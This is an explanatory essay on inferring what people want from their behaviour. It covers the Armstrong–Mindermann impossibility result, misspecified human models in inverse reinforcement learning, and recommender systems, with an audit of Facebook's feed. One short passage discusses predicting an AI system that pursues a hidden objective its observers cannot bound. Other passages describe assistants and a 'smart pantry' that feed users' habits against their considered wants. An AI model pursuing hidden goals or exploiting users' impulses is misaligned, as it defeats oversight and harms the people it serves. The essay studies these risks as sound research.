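An explanation within c bits of the simplest can still be much less likely. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so an explanation that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. If the sensible pair were ten bits simpler than any other, an observer who relied on simplicity would choose it with some confidence.

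Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct account of a person's wants and mistakes is far from the simplest. One of their arguments is that human error takes a lot of detail to describe. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, a case of anchoring bias. A full account of a person has to give the size of this effect for each kind of good, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because the person never makes a mistake in the indifferent and greedy pairs and always makes one in the anti-greedy pair.

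They also argue that a sensible pair contains information about whoever drew the line between wants and mistakes. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. The respondents disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes.

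These arguments are weaker than the proofs. They make it plausible that the sensible pair is complicated, but the person's policy is complicated too, since all her biases affect what she does. The arguments depend on how much longer the sensible pair is than the shortest program for the policy. If her brain chooses by representing what she wants and working out how to get it, the shortest program may do the same. The sensible pair would then add almost no length, and the degenerate pairs, which have to be built from the policy, would be slightly longer. Nobody has shown whether this is so.

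*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a reason to think that wants, at least, are less complicated than they look. Someone who sees Miriam get a flu shot can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and therefore that she wants to avoid the flu. We can also infer that a stranger would hate to be stung by a scorpion, even if we have never seen him near one. A few basic wants may therefore generate many others. But each inference assumes that people choose actions that help them get what they want. If Miriam reliably chose actions that frustrated her wants, the same shot would be evidence that she wants to have the flu.

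Physicists could also explain everything that happens by a "law" that simply lists it all, yet they trust simplicity to lead them to better laws, so one might worry that the argument proves too much. But physicists mostly want laws in order to predict, and someone who already knew the result of every possible experiment would have no predictions left to get wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the traveller would do in every situation, and still has to decide whether to help her reach B or keep her away from it.

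Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible pair and its reversal differ in complexity by at most a few bits, and which one is simpler may depend on the choice of programming language. Simplicity is therefore a weak basis for decisions that affect a person's welfare.

### People agree about what other people want

The obvious objection is that we infer what people want from their behaviour all the time. We can usually tell from someone's behaviour that she is angry, hungry, or doing something she will regret. Other people tend to agree with us, and she often does too.

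Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. People who reach the same conclusions must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Examples would be that people do not usually act against everything they want, and that paying more for wine because of your social security number is a mistake.

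They illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob has exactly the two cards that would give him four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he does have them, and hope to flatter him by losing. Her call is rational under either reward function, even though the two are exact opposites in this situation.

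We would normally find out by watching Alice in other situations, such as when Bob flirts with her or when she talks to her closest friends. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that this would work on a human Alice. But he points out that an agent could want Bob and still behave exactly like the money-loving Alice in every situation. We dismiss this agent only because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being. He concludes that learning what people want is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests extracting the assumptions people already use to infer one another's wants. A commenter objected that this only moves the problem, because people's methods of inferring wants are no easier to identify from behaviour than the wants themselves. Armstrong conceded that the problem is no easier, though he doesn't consider it insoluble.

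Another commenter on Armstrong's informal account argued that an observer could learn a lot about what someone wants from a few obvious facts. That morning the commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems to rule out any reward function that favours stabbing. Armstrong answered that ruling out particular reward functions is easy, but that a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the true one.

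*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario and leaves open which is right. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of wants and biases are enough for a system to learn to tell them apart, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia. In the pessimistic one, wants and biases are so entangled that the examples don't generalise. Armstrong argues that anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a taste, and closer to it than to some other biases. The system would then treat a psychology paper as just more predictable human writing. More intelligence would not help, just as it would not help a system classify images correctly when the labels are wrong. Which scenario holds is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

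### Wants as a useful description

A different objection is that wants are like the files on a computer. A complete physical description of the machine contains only voltages, which could be divided into "files" in countless absurd ways. We still say that computers have files, because files are a higher-level description and we keep the description that is useful.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong accepts that wants are a description of this kind. He compares them to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett adopts the stance to predict behaviour, but a helper needs to know which wants to satisfy, and a description that predicts very well can be useless or harmful for that purpose. The reversed pair is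 the clearest case, since it predicts the traveller's behaviour as well as the sensible pair does and is almost as short.

A reader called Veedrac replied to Armstrong with an analogy to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things larger numbers or smaller ones, and neither scale is simpler, but some things are still hotter than others. In the same way, Veedrac argued, the choice between (p, R) and (−p, −R) is a choice about how to model people, and it remains a fact that people like happiness better than agony.

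This seems right about people, but it doesn't let us infer wants from behaviour alone. We know which end of a thermometer is hot because we can check it against something else, such as ice or a flame. For wants, the corresponding check would be against how things feel to the person, or what happens in her brain when she likes something. Veedrac thinks such facts settle what she wants. Armstrong thinks a generic outside observer would find no specific preferences that we objectively have. He argues that even a superintelligent AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly could conclude, without being mistaken, that we are fully rational. The theorem doesn't show which of them is right, because it concerns only what can be inferred from a policy.

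In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for any deterministic behaviour, an observer can attribute to the system a goal and beliefs about its surroundings that make that behaviour the only optimal one. For example, the observer can always suppose that the system believes it will lose all chance of success as soon as it does anything other than what it actually does. They doubt that this would ever be a useful explanation of a real agent, but acknowledge that their framework offers no way to tell which descriptions are better. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what an agent can remember and compute.

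### What evolution and the brain can add

Evolution produced the human planner, so biology might help us decide which planners to take seriously. Armstrong's informal account includes an agent that keeps pressing one of two buttons. After an outsider presses a third button, X, the agent switches to the other. Pressing X might be like coercive brain surgery, or like releasing the agent from annoying social obligations, or it might change what gives the agent pleasure. A commenter suggested using biology to decide, by counting the change as damage if it reduced the agent's evolutionary fitness.

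But evolutionary fitness is a poor guide to what people want, as Christiano's example of reproductive success showed. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use they can of limited time and mental effort. The theory might explain many apparent biases as sensible shortcuts for the conditions in which our ancestors lived, so an observer could use it to judge which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what increases their evolutionary fitness.

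*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that the theory of resource rationality may avoid the identifiability problem where a preference for simplicity does not. Psychologists can test claims about memory and attention separately from claims about what someone wants. Limits on memory would explain why a person forgets an appointment, but they don't support the hypothesis that her planner seeks out the worst option. The paper also links a person's preferences to what she would do if she were more thoughtful, reflective and informed, but it is still a normative assumption that her more reflective choices express her wants and her hurried ones do not.

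The theorem leaves out evidence from brain structure. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann write out two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below one half. Both call in the hand described, but anyone who reads the code can see that Alice wants money in the first and Bob in the second. This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled with their functions.

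Armstrong proposes looking for the mental models in which a person marks some outcomes as better than others, and using those marks to work out her preferences. The commenter who had raised the problem of identifying people's methods called this the most promising approach he knew of, but found gaps in it. For example, when you imagine what a friend would like, your brain contains a small model of your friend that also marks outcomes as better or worse, and an observer has to know that those marks aren't yours.

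### How far the reply succeeds

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem, David Hume's point that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be. The comparison fits only loosely, because "the traveller wants to reach B" describes her and doesn't by itself tell anyone what to do. Hume's point applies more directly to the word "mistake", since calling a choice a mistake means judging it by a standard.

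A closer parallel is interpreting a stranger whose language we don't know. If we know neither what she believes nor what her words mean, we can make almost any translation fit by attributing odd enough beliefs to her. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis both held that an interpreter has to be charitable and assume that the stranger is mostly reasonable and right about the world. Charity rules out the anti-greedy traveller. It helps less with the woman who scrolls at bedtime, because we can interpret her as mostly reasonable whether she enjoys the phone or gives in to it.

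Armstrong's reply is logically correct, because human agreement, useful descriptions and evolution each narrow down the candidates only by adding something that the policy doesn't contain. But the reply doesn't show that these additions are arbitrary, or even doubtful. Some are ordinary empirical claims about how memory or attention works, and calling them normative makes them sound more like matters of opinion than they are. Others, such as counting anchoring as an error rather than a taste, seem to need a judgement that no experiment could replace.

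Weak assumptions can also reveal part of what someone wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what to do, and assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero over time. That rules out someone who always picks the worst option, and it lets an observer infer her preferred action in each situation, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. Assuming noisy rationality instead lets the paper bound the error in the whole inferred reward function, with a bound that depends on how often she visits each situation. But a perfectly noisy-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action exactly, which real people can't do. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an observer who relies on a wrong model of someone's wants may make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

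## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

Researchers still infer wants from behaviour by assuming a model of how people choose, usually noisy rationality or something close to it. Nobody believes these models are exactly right, and researchers call the mismatch between the assumed model and the way people really choose misspecification. How much it matters depends on how errors in the model affect the inferred reward function. If small errors in the model always led to small errors in the reward function, psychologists could keep improving the models until the remaining error did no harm. Better models would offer much less protection if a tiny error could reverse the conclusion about what a person wants.

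### Beliefs look like wants

Suppose a man will pay up to 2 to avoid a possible loss. He may think the loss is 20% likely and would cost him 10, or that it is 10% likely and would cost him 20. In both cases the probability times the cost is 2, and we can infer only that product from what he will pay.

A helper needs to know which loss the man fears. If the true chance of the loss is 10%, a man who fears a loss of 10 overestimates the risk. Properly informed, he would pay no more than 1 for insurance, so a helper who buys it for him at 1.5 wastes his money. The same insurance is a good deal for a man who fears a loss of 20. The helper could tell the man that the chance is 10% and see whether his offer drops to 1, but this works only if the man believes the helper.

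Economists usually get around the problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then estimate the probabilities from records of what happened and treat the person's beliefs as known. In their August 2026 review of the field, Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Without it, there are many more unknowns. With ten situations and four actions in each, there were already 40 unknown rewards and only 30 equations. If the person's beliefs are unknown too, each of the 40 combinations of situation and action adds nine independent probabilities for what she expects to happen next. Including the discount factor, that makes 401 unknowns with the same 30 equations.

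Some newer methods learn rewards from recorded behaviour without estimating probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still depend on rational expectations, because they use what happened after each action in place of what the person expected to happen.

Researchers can also assume what people want and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With the reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the economists could infer how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. They attribute the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. It is reasonable to assume what a server wants because tennis has rules, which is not true of a woman using her phone at bedtime. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring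 the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly, or on determining whether poor choices come from limited ability or mistaken beliefs.

### Misread actions, options and plans

An observer who is wrong about a person's beliefs, memory or other traits can reach the wrong conclusion about what that person wants. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a man who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. An observer who assumes he knew will conclude that he wanted a walk. Another person keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them, and an observer whose model of people leaves out forgetting may infer that she likes resetting passwords.

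Even listing a person's actions requires assumptions. If a pilot hits an attacker by reflex, software that labels actions in a video has to classify the blow as either chosen or involuntary. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an IRL system cannot learn which label is right, because it never observes the mental processes that connect wants to actions.

An observer may also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper one with more peanuts and duller packaging. A robot that assumes she compared them will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

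An experiment measured the damage by simulating people who showed a robot how to cross a grid with patches of lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. Each simulated person demonstrated the best route she could, but the robot was wrong about which routes were available to her. The experiment compared the robot's later performance with what it would have achieved had it known her real options. It covered five kinds of error, with 24 cases of each.

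The median loss was zero for all five, because most errors did not change the robot's behaviour. The average loss was close to zero, between −0.04 and 0.04 points, when the best route was one of the person's options. It was 0.228 when the best route was not one of her options but the robot's list included everything she could do. When the best route was not one of her options, and her options and the robot's list each included routes the other lacked, the average loss rose to 2.059 and the largest was 24.7. In some of those cases her demonstration was the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that she was trying to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

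Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. That advice would not help the peanut shopper. She chose the worst packet on the robot's list because it was the only one she noticed, so the robot had already assumed too many options.

Long-term plans cause a different difficulty. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal but predicts she will reach it on day 99 is wrong on both days 99 and 100, so it scores worse, although it is much closer to the truth. The difference becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first model predicts that she will ignore it.

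Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect a model with the right goal to better predict details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam, but that this is not guaranteed. In language modelling, they note, models that treated a sentence as little more than a string of words predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees, despite the linguistic theory behind the trees. They add that most records of behaviour cover many people briefly. A company that follows one person for years sees mainly what she does online, so it may record that she read course notes but not that she passed the exam or got a job afterwards.

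### Knowing what an agent wants is not enough to predict it

Not knowing an agent's beliefs also limits prediction, even when the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the system picks whatever it expects to work best, that the observer knows what counts as success, and that the system is right about the effects of its decisions in familiar conditions. They then ask what the system will do in conditions where nobody has observed it.

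In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure is good in 40% of patients. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. Nothing changes for the 40% whose blood pressure was already good, and they give treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points in the overall success rate. But the other 60% have never had good blood pressure, and the system may believe anything about how they will respond. If it believes they will all respond only to treatment 1, the lead grows to 80 points. If it believes they will all respond only to treatment 0, treatment 1 falls 40 points behind. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

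The range narrows if the observer has watched the system in several environments. If the system learns only that something has changed, but not how, the range is as wide as possible and the observer cannot rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues a hidden objective. Suppose the observer knows only that the system has at least a 90% chance of counting a patient's recovery as a success. The guaranteed lower limit on treatment 1's lead then falls from −40 points to −64. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's objective relates to recovery, they cannot use its behaviour to put any limit on what it prefers in the new conditions. An observer of people is usually between these cases, with a rough idea of what they want and believe.

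### Biases can help an observer who knows about them

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Working on it lowers her utility by 1, and finishing it brings a reward that an observer wants to estimate. If Alice were perfectly rational, she would do the work on the first day or not at all, since waiting would only make her slightly worse off. Instead, she keeps putting it off and finishes on the last day.

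Steinhardt and Evans ran this case with two models. The first assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the paper. Once she finished it, the model explained the whole sequence by a high level of noise, and after nine days of observations its estimate of the reward was roughly back where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which people give too much weight to the immediate present, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

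Chan, Critch and Dragan studied such errors more systematically in *Human irrationality*. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so nobody can check inferences about it. A rational planner adds the immediate reward of each action to the discounted value of what is likely to follow, and picks the action with the highest total. The researchers created eight kinds of irrational planner by altering parts of this calculation. For example, some were too optimistic about what would happen, and others looked only a few steps ahead.

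The experiment tested the planners in 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The observer saw up to 30 of the person's actions and used Bayes' rule to work out how likely each of 64 possible reward functions was. The observer knew the kind and strength of the person's irrationality.

At some strength, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality let the observer learn more about the reward than perfect rationality did. The exception was a planner that distorts gains and losses. Irrationality can help because a rational person often does the same thing whatever she wants, while some irrational people act differently depending on what they want.

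A driving simulation shows how this happens. A driver wants to keep up her speed while moving into a lane with two slower cars, and the observer has to work out which of four weights she gives to speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the cars however much weight she gives to speed. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she merges if speed matters little to her, but drives off the road to overtake them if it matters a lot.

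| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss for the true reward (nats) | Information gained (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

An observer who considered all four weights equally likely would have a log loss of 1.386, so watching the far-sighted driver barely helped. Watching the most short-sighted driver helped about as much as narrowing the four weights down to two.

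These gains disappear if the observer gets the bias wrong. When the observer assumed noisy rationality, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did, both in the random environments and in the driving simulation.

Evidence can leave an observer worse off than no evidence. Suppose a woman can take a nearby reward worth 1 to her or go for a distant one, and the observer thinks it equally likely that she values the distant one at 4 or at 1. She values it at 4, but she plans only a few steps ahead and never considers it, so she always takes the nearby one. The observer assumes she is noisily rational, with β = 1 and no discounting. Under that assumption, someone who valued the distant reward at 4 would take the nearby one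 only 4.7% of the time, while someone who valued both at 1 would take the nearby one half the time. After one choice, the observer's probability that she values the distant reward at 4 falls from 50% to 8.7%. After three choices it is below 0.1%, and more data will only make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

The observer did not need a perfect model of the bias. In many cases, assuming the right kind of irrationality at the wrong strength worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also worked better than assuming none. This is encouraging, provided the observer already knows roughly which bias to look for.

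### When a better model guarantees a better answer

The strongest positive result comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), who ask in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether the error in the inferred reward must shrink as the model of the person gets closer to the truth. The reward function depends on a list of numbers θ, such as how much a person values each of several outcomes. The observer picks the θ that makes the recorded behaviour most likely under the assumed model, and the error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ.

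The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the model's error as the extra log loss from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. If a person does something 70% of the time and the model assigns it a probability of 70%, the divergence is zero.

Their first main result, Theorem 2, applies when actions lie on a continuous scale, like the angle of a steering wheel. It shows that for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the person's policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and under every reward function, and even if each recorded action was the person's most likely one. The theorem states that the squared error can exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards, but the proof supports only about a quarter. If the estimate falls in the middle of the range, the truth is at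 most half the range away, and half squared is a quarter. Even with this correction, the worst-case error does not shrink as the model improves.

The proof constructs a very strange person. In the paper's example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ is near 0 if she likes low numbers and near 1 if she likes high ones. She likes low numbers, but she wildly overvalues a tiny interval around the exact number that the observer happens to record, which is 1. The observer sees her pick 1 and infers that she likes high numbers. The interval is so narrow that her overall policy barely differs from the model.

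Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Real biases do not single out exactly the actions in a researcher's dataset. The recorded action is also unrepresentative, because she would rarely choose a number in such a narrow interval or very close to it.

Theorem 3 rules such people out and gives a guarantee:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̂)].

Here θ̂ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true reward, π* is the person's real policy, and π̂ is the assumed model. The average on the left is over the datasets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations she encounters. Halving the divergence halves the largest error the theorem allows. The paper concludes that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. This is slightly stronger than it proves, since the error could rise for a while as the model is refined without reaching the limit.

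The number c comes from the theorem's main condition, strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. So an action that becomes less likely as θ rises cannot become more likely again as θ rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Simple problems can violate this condition, even though it seems natural. In a small maze that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

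The guarantee also applies to two specific biases. If the person has false beliefs about what her actions will do, or discounts the future more steeply than the model assumes, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of that error. But the constants can be very large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a difference of 0.01 between her beliefs and the model's allows a divergence of up to 8 nats. The limit is useless in this case, because a model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.386 nats.

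The experimental results are more encouraging than these constants. In three grid environments, a simulated person tried to reach a goal worth 3 while avoiding lava, and could settle for a closer square worth 1. Her moves went wrong 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. The divergence and the error in the inferred value of the goal both grew as the bias grew, but small divergences always went with small errors.

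The same pattern held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players either misjudged the strength of the engines or had not finished learning the game.

For the last test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten real people playing a version of the game with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The closer the model came to how people play, the more accurately the observer located the pad.

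This is good evidence that natural biases need not behave like the one in Theorem 2. But the test was small, with ten people playing one game, and the researchers knew where the pad was. They could learn how people fly when trying to reach a particular spot, whereas an observer normally has to assume that link between wants and actions.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Theorem 3 assumes that the true reward is identifiable once the observer knows exactly how the person chooses. Hong and colleagues call this assumption rather strong and treat identifiability as a separate question. So the theorem does not help with ambiguities that remain even when the model of choice is exactly right, such as potential shaping. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the guarantee when its conditions fail could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

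A small divergence can also accompany a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person repeatedly decides whether to start something that yields a reward 50 steps later, and the reward is worth 2 to her. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the reward is worth only about 0.01 when she decides, and under noisy rationality she starts 50.3% of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will infer that the reward is worth 0.134, about 15 times too low. Yet given the real reward, the observer's model would predict that she starts 53.8% of the time, a divergence of only 0.0026 nats.

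This does not contradict Theorem 3. Her choices hardly depend on such a distant payoff, so c is tiny and 2/c is more than 300,000. The theorem therefore allows a squared error of over 700, while the actual squared error is about 3.5. The guarantee is weakest for distant consequences, such as those for someone's health or career, where a helper would often be most useful.

Other mistakes about the person do no harm. If the observer gets only the noise level wrong in a simple choice like this one, every inferred preference is too large or too small by the same factor, and a helper who relies on them will still make the right decisions. The kind of error can therefore matter more than its size. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) give exact conditions for how a person's policy may differ from each of the standard models before the model leads to faulty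 conclusions about the reward. Hong and colleagues instead give a single rate for any model that satisfies log-concavity.

A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines whether a small mistake leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred reward, treating small changes in the observed policy and wrong model parameters separately. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this question will persist because psychology can make models of behaviour more and more accurate but will never realistically remove every error.

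A model can also predict a person's choices accurately while being wrong about her preferences. Suppose Model B is true of the woman with the phone, so she prefers sleep by 1 but temptation pulls her towards scrolling. A researcher who assumes noisy rationality without temptation will arrive at Model A, in which she prefers scrolling by 0.847. The squared error in the estimate of her preference is 1.847², or 3.41, yet the two models predict her evenings equally well.

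The divergence in Theorem 3 compares her behaviour with what the assumed model would predict from her true wants. For someone who prefers sleep by 1, noisy rationality predicts scrolling on only 27% of nights, and the divergence is 0.40 nats. A researcher who could see this number would know that the model was wrong, but calculating it requires knowing what she wants, which the researcher is trying to find out. The researcher can check only how well the model fits with the best-fitting reward, and here that fit is perfect.

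More varied data would not necessarily expose the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment for his addiction existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many hypothetical situations. Most of us would still not conclude that a helper should offer him cigarettes, because we know something about addiction that we did not learn from predicting his behaviour.

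## Systems that predict clicks and approval well but serve people badly

A shop that learned Bob's habits would recommend cigarettes to him, and he would buy them. The shop's software would have predicted his behavior accurately. Many companies run similar software. They record what people click, watch or rate highly, train a model to predict it, and show each person whatever the model ranks highest. Researchers have compared several of these systems with what users say they want. Each study compares two imperfect measures of what people want, and someone has to decide which to trust.

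### The inversion problem

The designers of such systems often care about something their data don't record. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, use that name for any task in which the goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but the data record only behaviour. The designer has to infer the mental state from the behaviour, which requires a theory of how mental states produce behaviour.

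They compare the task to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, but the crew needs the distance to the object. If sound travels through the water at 1,500 metres per second, an echo that returns after two seconds comes from 1,500 metres away. If it travels at 1,450, the object is 50 metres closer. The speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, and the crew can't work it out by collecting more two-second echoes. Inferring what people want from their choices requires psychology, just as inferring distance from echo times requires physics. But a list of someone's choices is easier to mistake for a list of what she wants than a list of echo times is for a picture of the sea.

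The main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that watches what its owner eats and orders groceries to match. It never runs out of milk, and it finds new foods that she likes. But the owner can't leave a bag of Doritos unfinished, so she has always bought just a few small bags. The pantry orders large bags, then more of them, and she eats far more than she wants to. The manufacturer gains nothing from this, since it sells the pantry like any other appliance and hopes she will recommend it to her friends.

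A longer record would improve only the predictions, as with the woman and her phone. The pantry might predict that its owner will eat most on Thursday evenings and stock a bag every Thursday. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in personal AI assistants, which may offer to do more of a student's homework because she has asked for this before, even though she took the course to learn the subject.

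Kleinberg and colleagues also find the problem in software that automates expert work. Developers of software that reads X-rays usually train it on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have independent evidence of what was wrong with the patient. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgement. The developers want to capture a radiologist's expertise, but the data record her diagnosis on a particular afternoon. Research suggests that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. After several negative X-rays in a row, they may also feel that a positive one is due. A model that predicts their diagnoses well copies these errors along with the expertise. The usual test doesn't reveal this, because it compares the model's answers with more diagnoses of the same kind.

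Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such software that takes fatigue into account, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. Recording it would not be enough, because a model with this information could predict her diagnoses more accurately by predicting more mistakes late in the day. To get her best judgement, the developers would have to use the model to predict what she would have said when fresh, and they would do so because they know that tiredness impairs judgement.

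Some predictions can be checked against an outside standard. Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call a shorter, wider, roughly oval one. A model trained on their calls would learn the oval, and anyone could find the error by checking the rule book. No such standard exists for what the pantry's owner wants. We know that she wants to eat fewer Doritos only because that is part of the story. Kleinberg and colleagues take people's preferences to be what they would choose if they chose more deliberately, and concede that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences". The pantry example therefore shows how a good predictor could serve her badly, but evidence that this happens has to come from real systems.

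### Quick reactions on Facebook

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2023) compared two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from people's reactions while scrolling. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from decisions about whom to add. Users in a survey of 300 said they gave these decisions more thought. Psychologists have found that people show more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones. If the algorithms copy the decisions they learn from, News Feed should favour the user's own group more than People You May Know does.

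In the United States, 662 Facebook users shared their screens with research assistants, who noted the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each poster. The users rated how much they wanted to see each poster's posts, from 1 to 7. On average, the feed placed posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by equally rated people of other races. The ratings showed no significant preference for either group. Among 436 of these users, the friend suggestions showed no detectable bias, and the data rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

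The team repeated the audit with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. The feed put posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The friend suggestions again showed no clear bias, but the sample was too small to rule out a bias of up to 0.84 places.

A shift of about one place in 60 is small, although it matters more if people read only the first few posts. In a subgroup of 104 American users, members of the user's own group had written 44.7% of the ten posts the user rated highest, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten the user had reacted to or commented on. The feed therefore showed more posts from the user's own group than the user's ratings favored, but fewer than the user's reactions and comments did. But these users could react only to posts Facebook had shown them, so the last figure partly reflects how Facebook selected posts.

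Agan and colleagues tested the effect of haste directly in an experiment where people chose four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Others had five minutes, were told this was not much, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The table shows how much the participants and the algorithms favoured films recommended by someone from the participant's own group.

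| | 981 people from the general population | 753 white men |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' choices, hurried | 3.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Participants' choices, unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Algorithm trained on hurried choices | 2.7 places | 3.3 places |
| Algorithm trained on unhurried choices | About 1 place | 1.9 places |

The first sample fits the theory. In the second, neither group's choices showed a statistically significant bias, and hurry did not increase it, yet both algorithms still favoured the participant's own group. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm removes noise by averaging over many choices, and sorting can then magnify a small difference. Suppose an algorithm expects a user to click on her own group's posts 10.1% of the time and on otherwise similar posts 10% of the time. Nobody watching her would notice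 the difference, but a list sorted by predicted clicks puts all of her own group's posts first. A less accurate model might miss the difference and mix the posts together. The second sample shows how an algorithm can amplify a slight bias, but it adds little to the evidence that haste makes people more biased.

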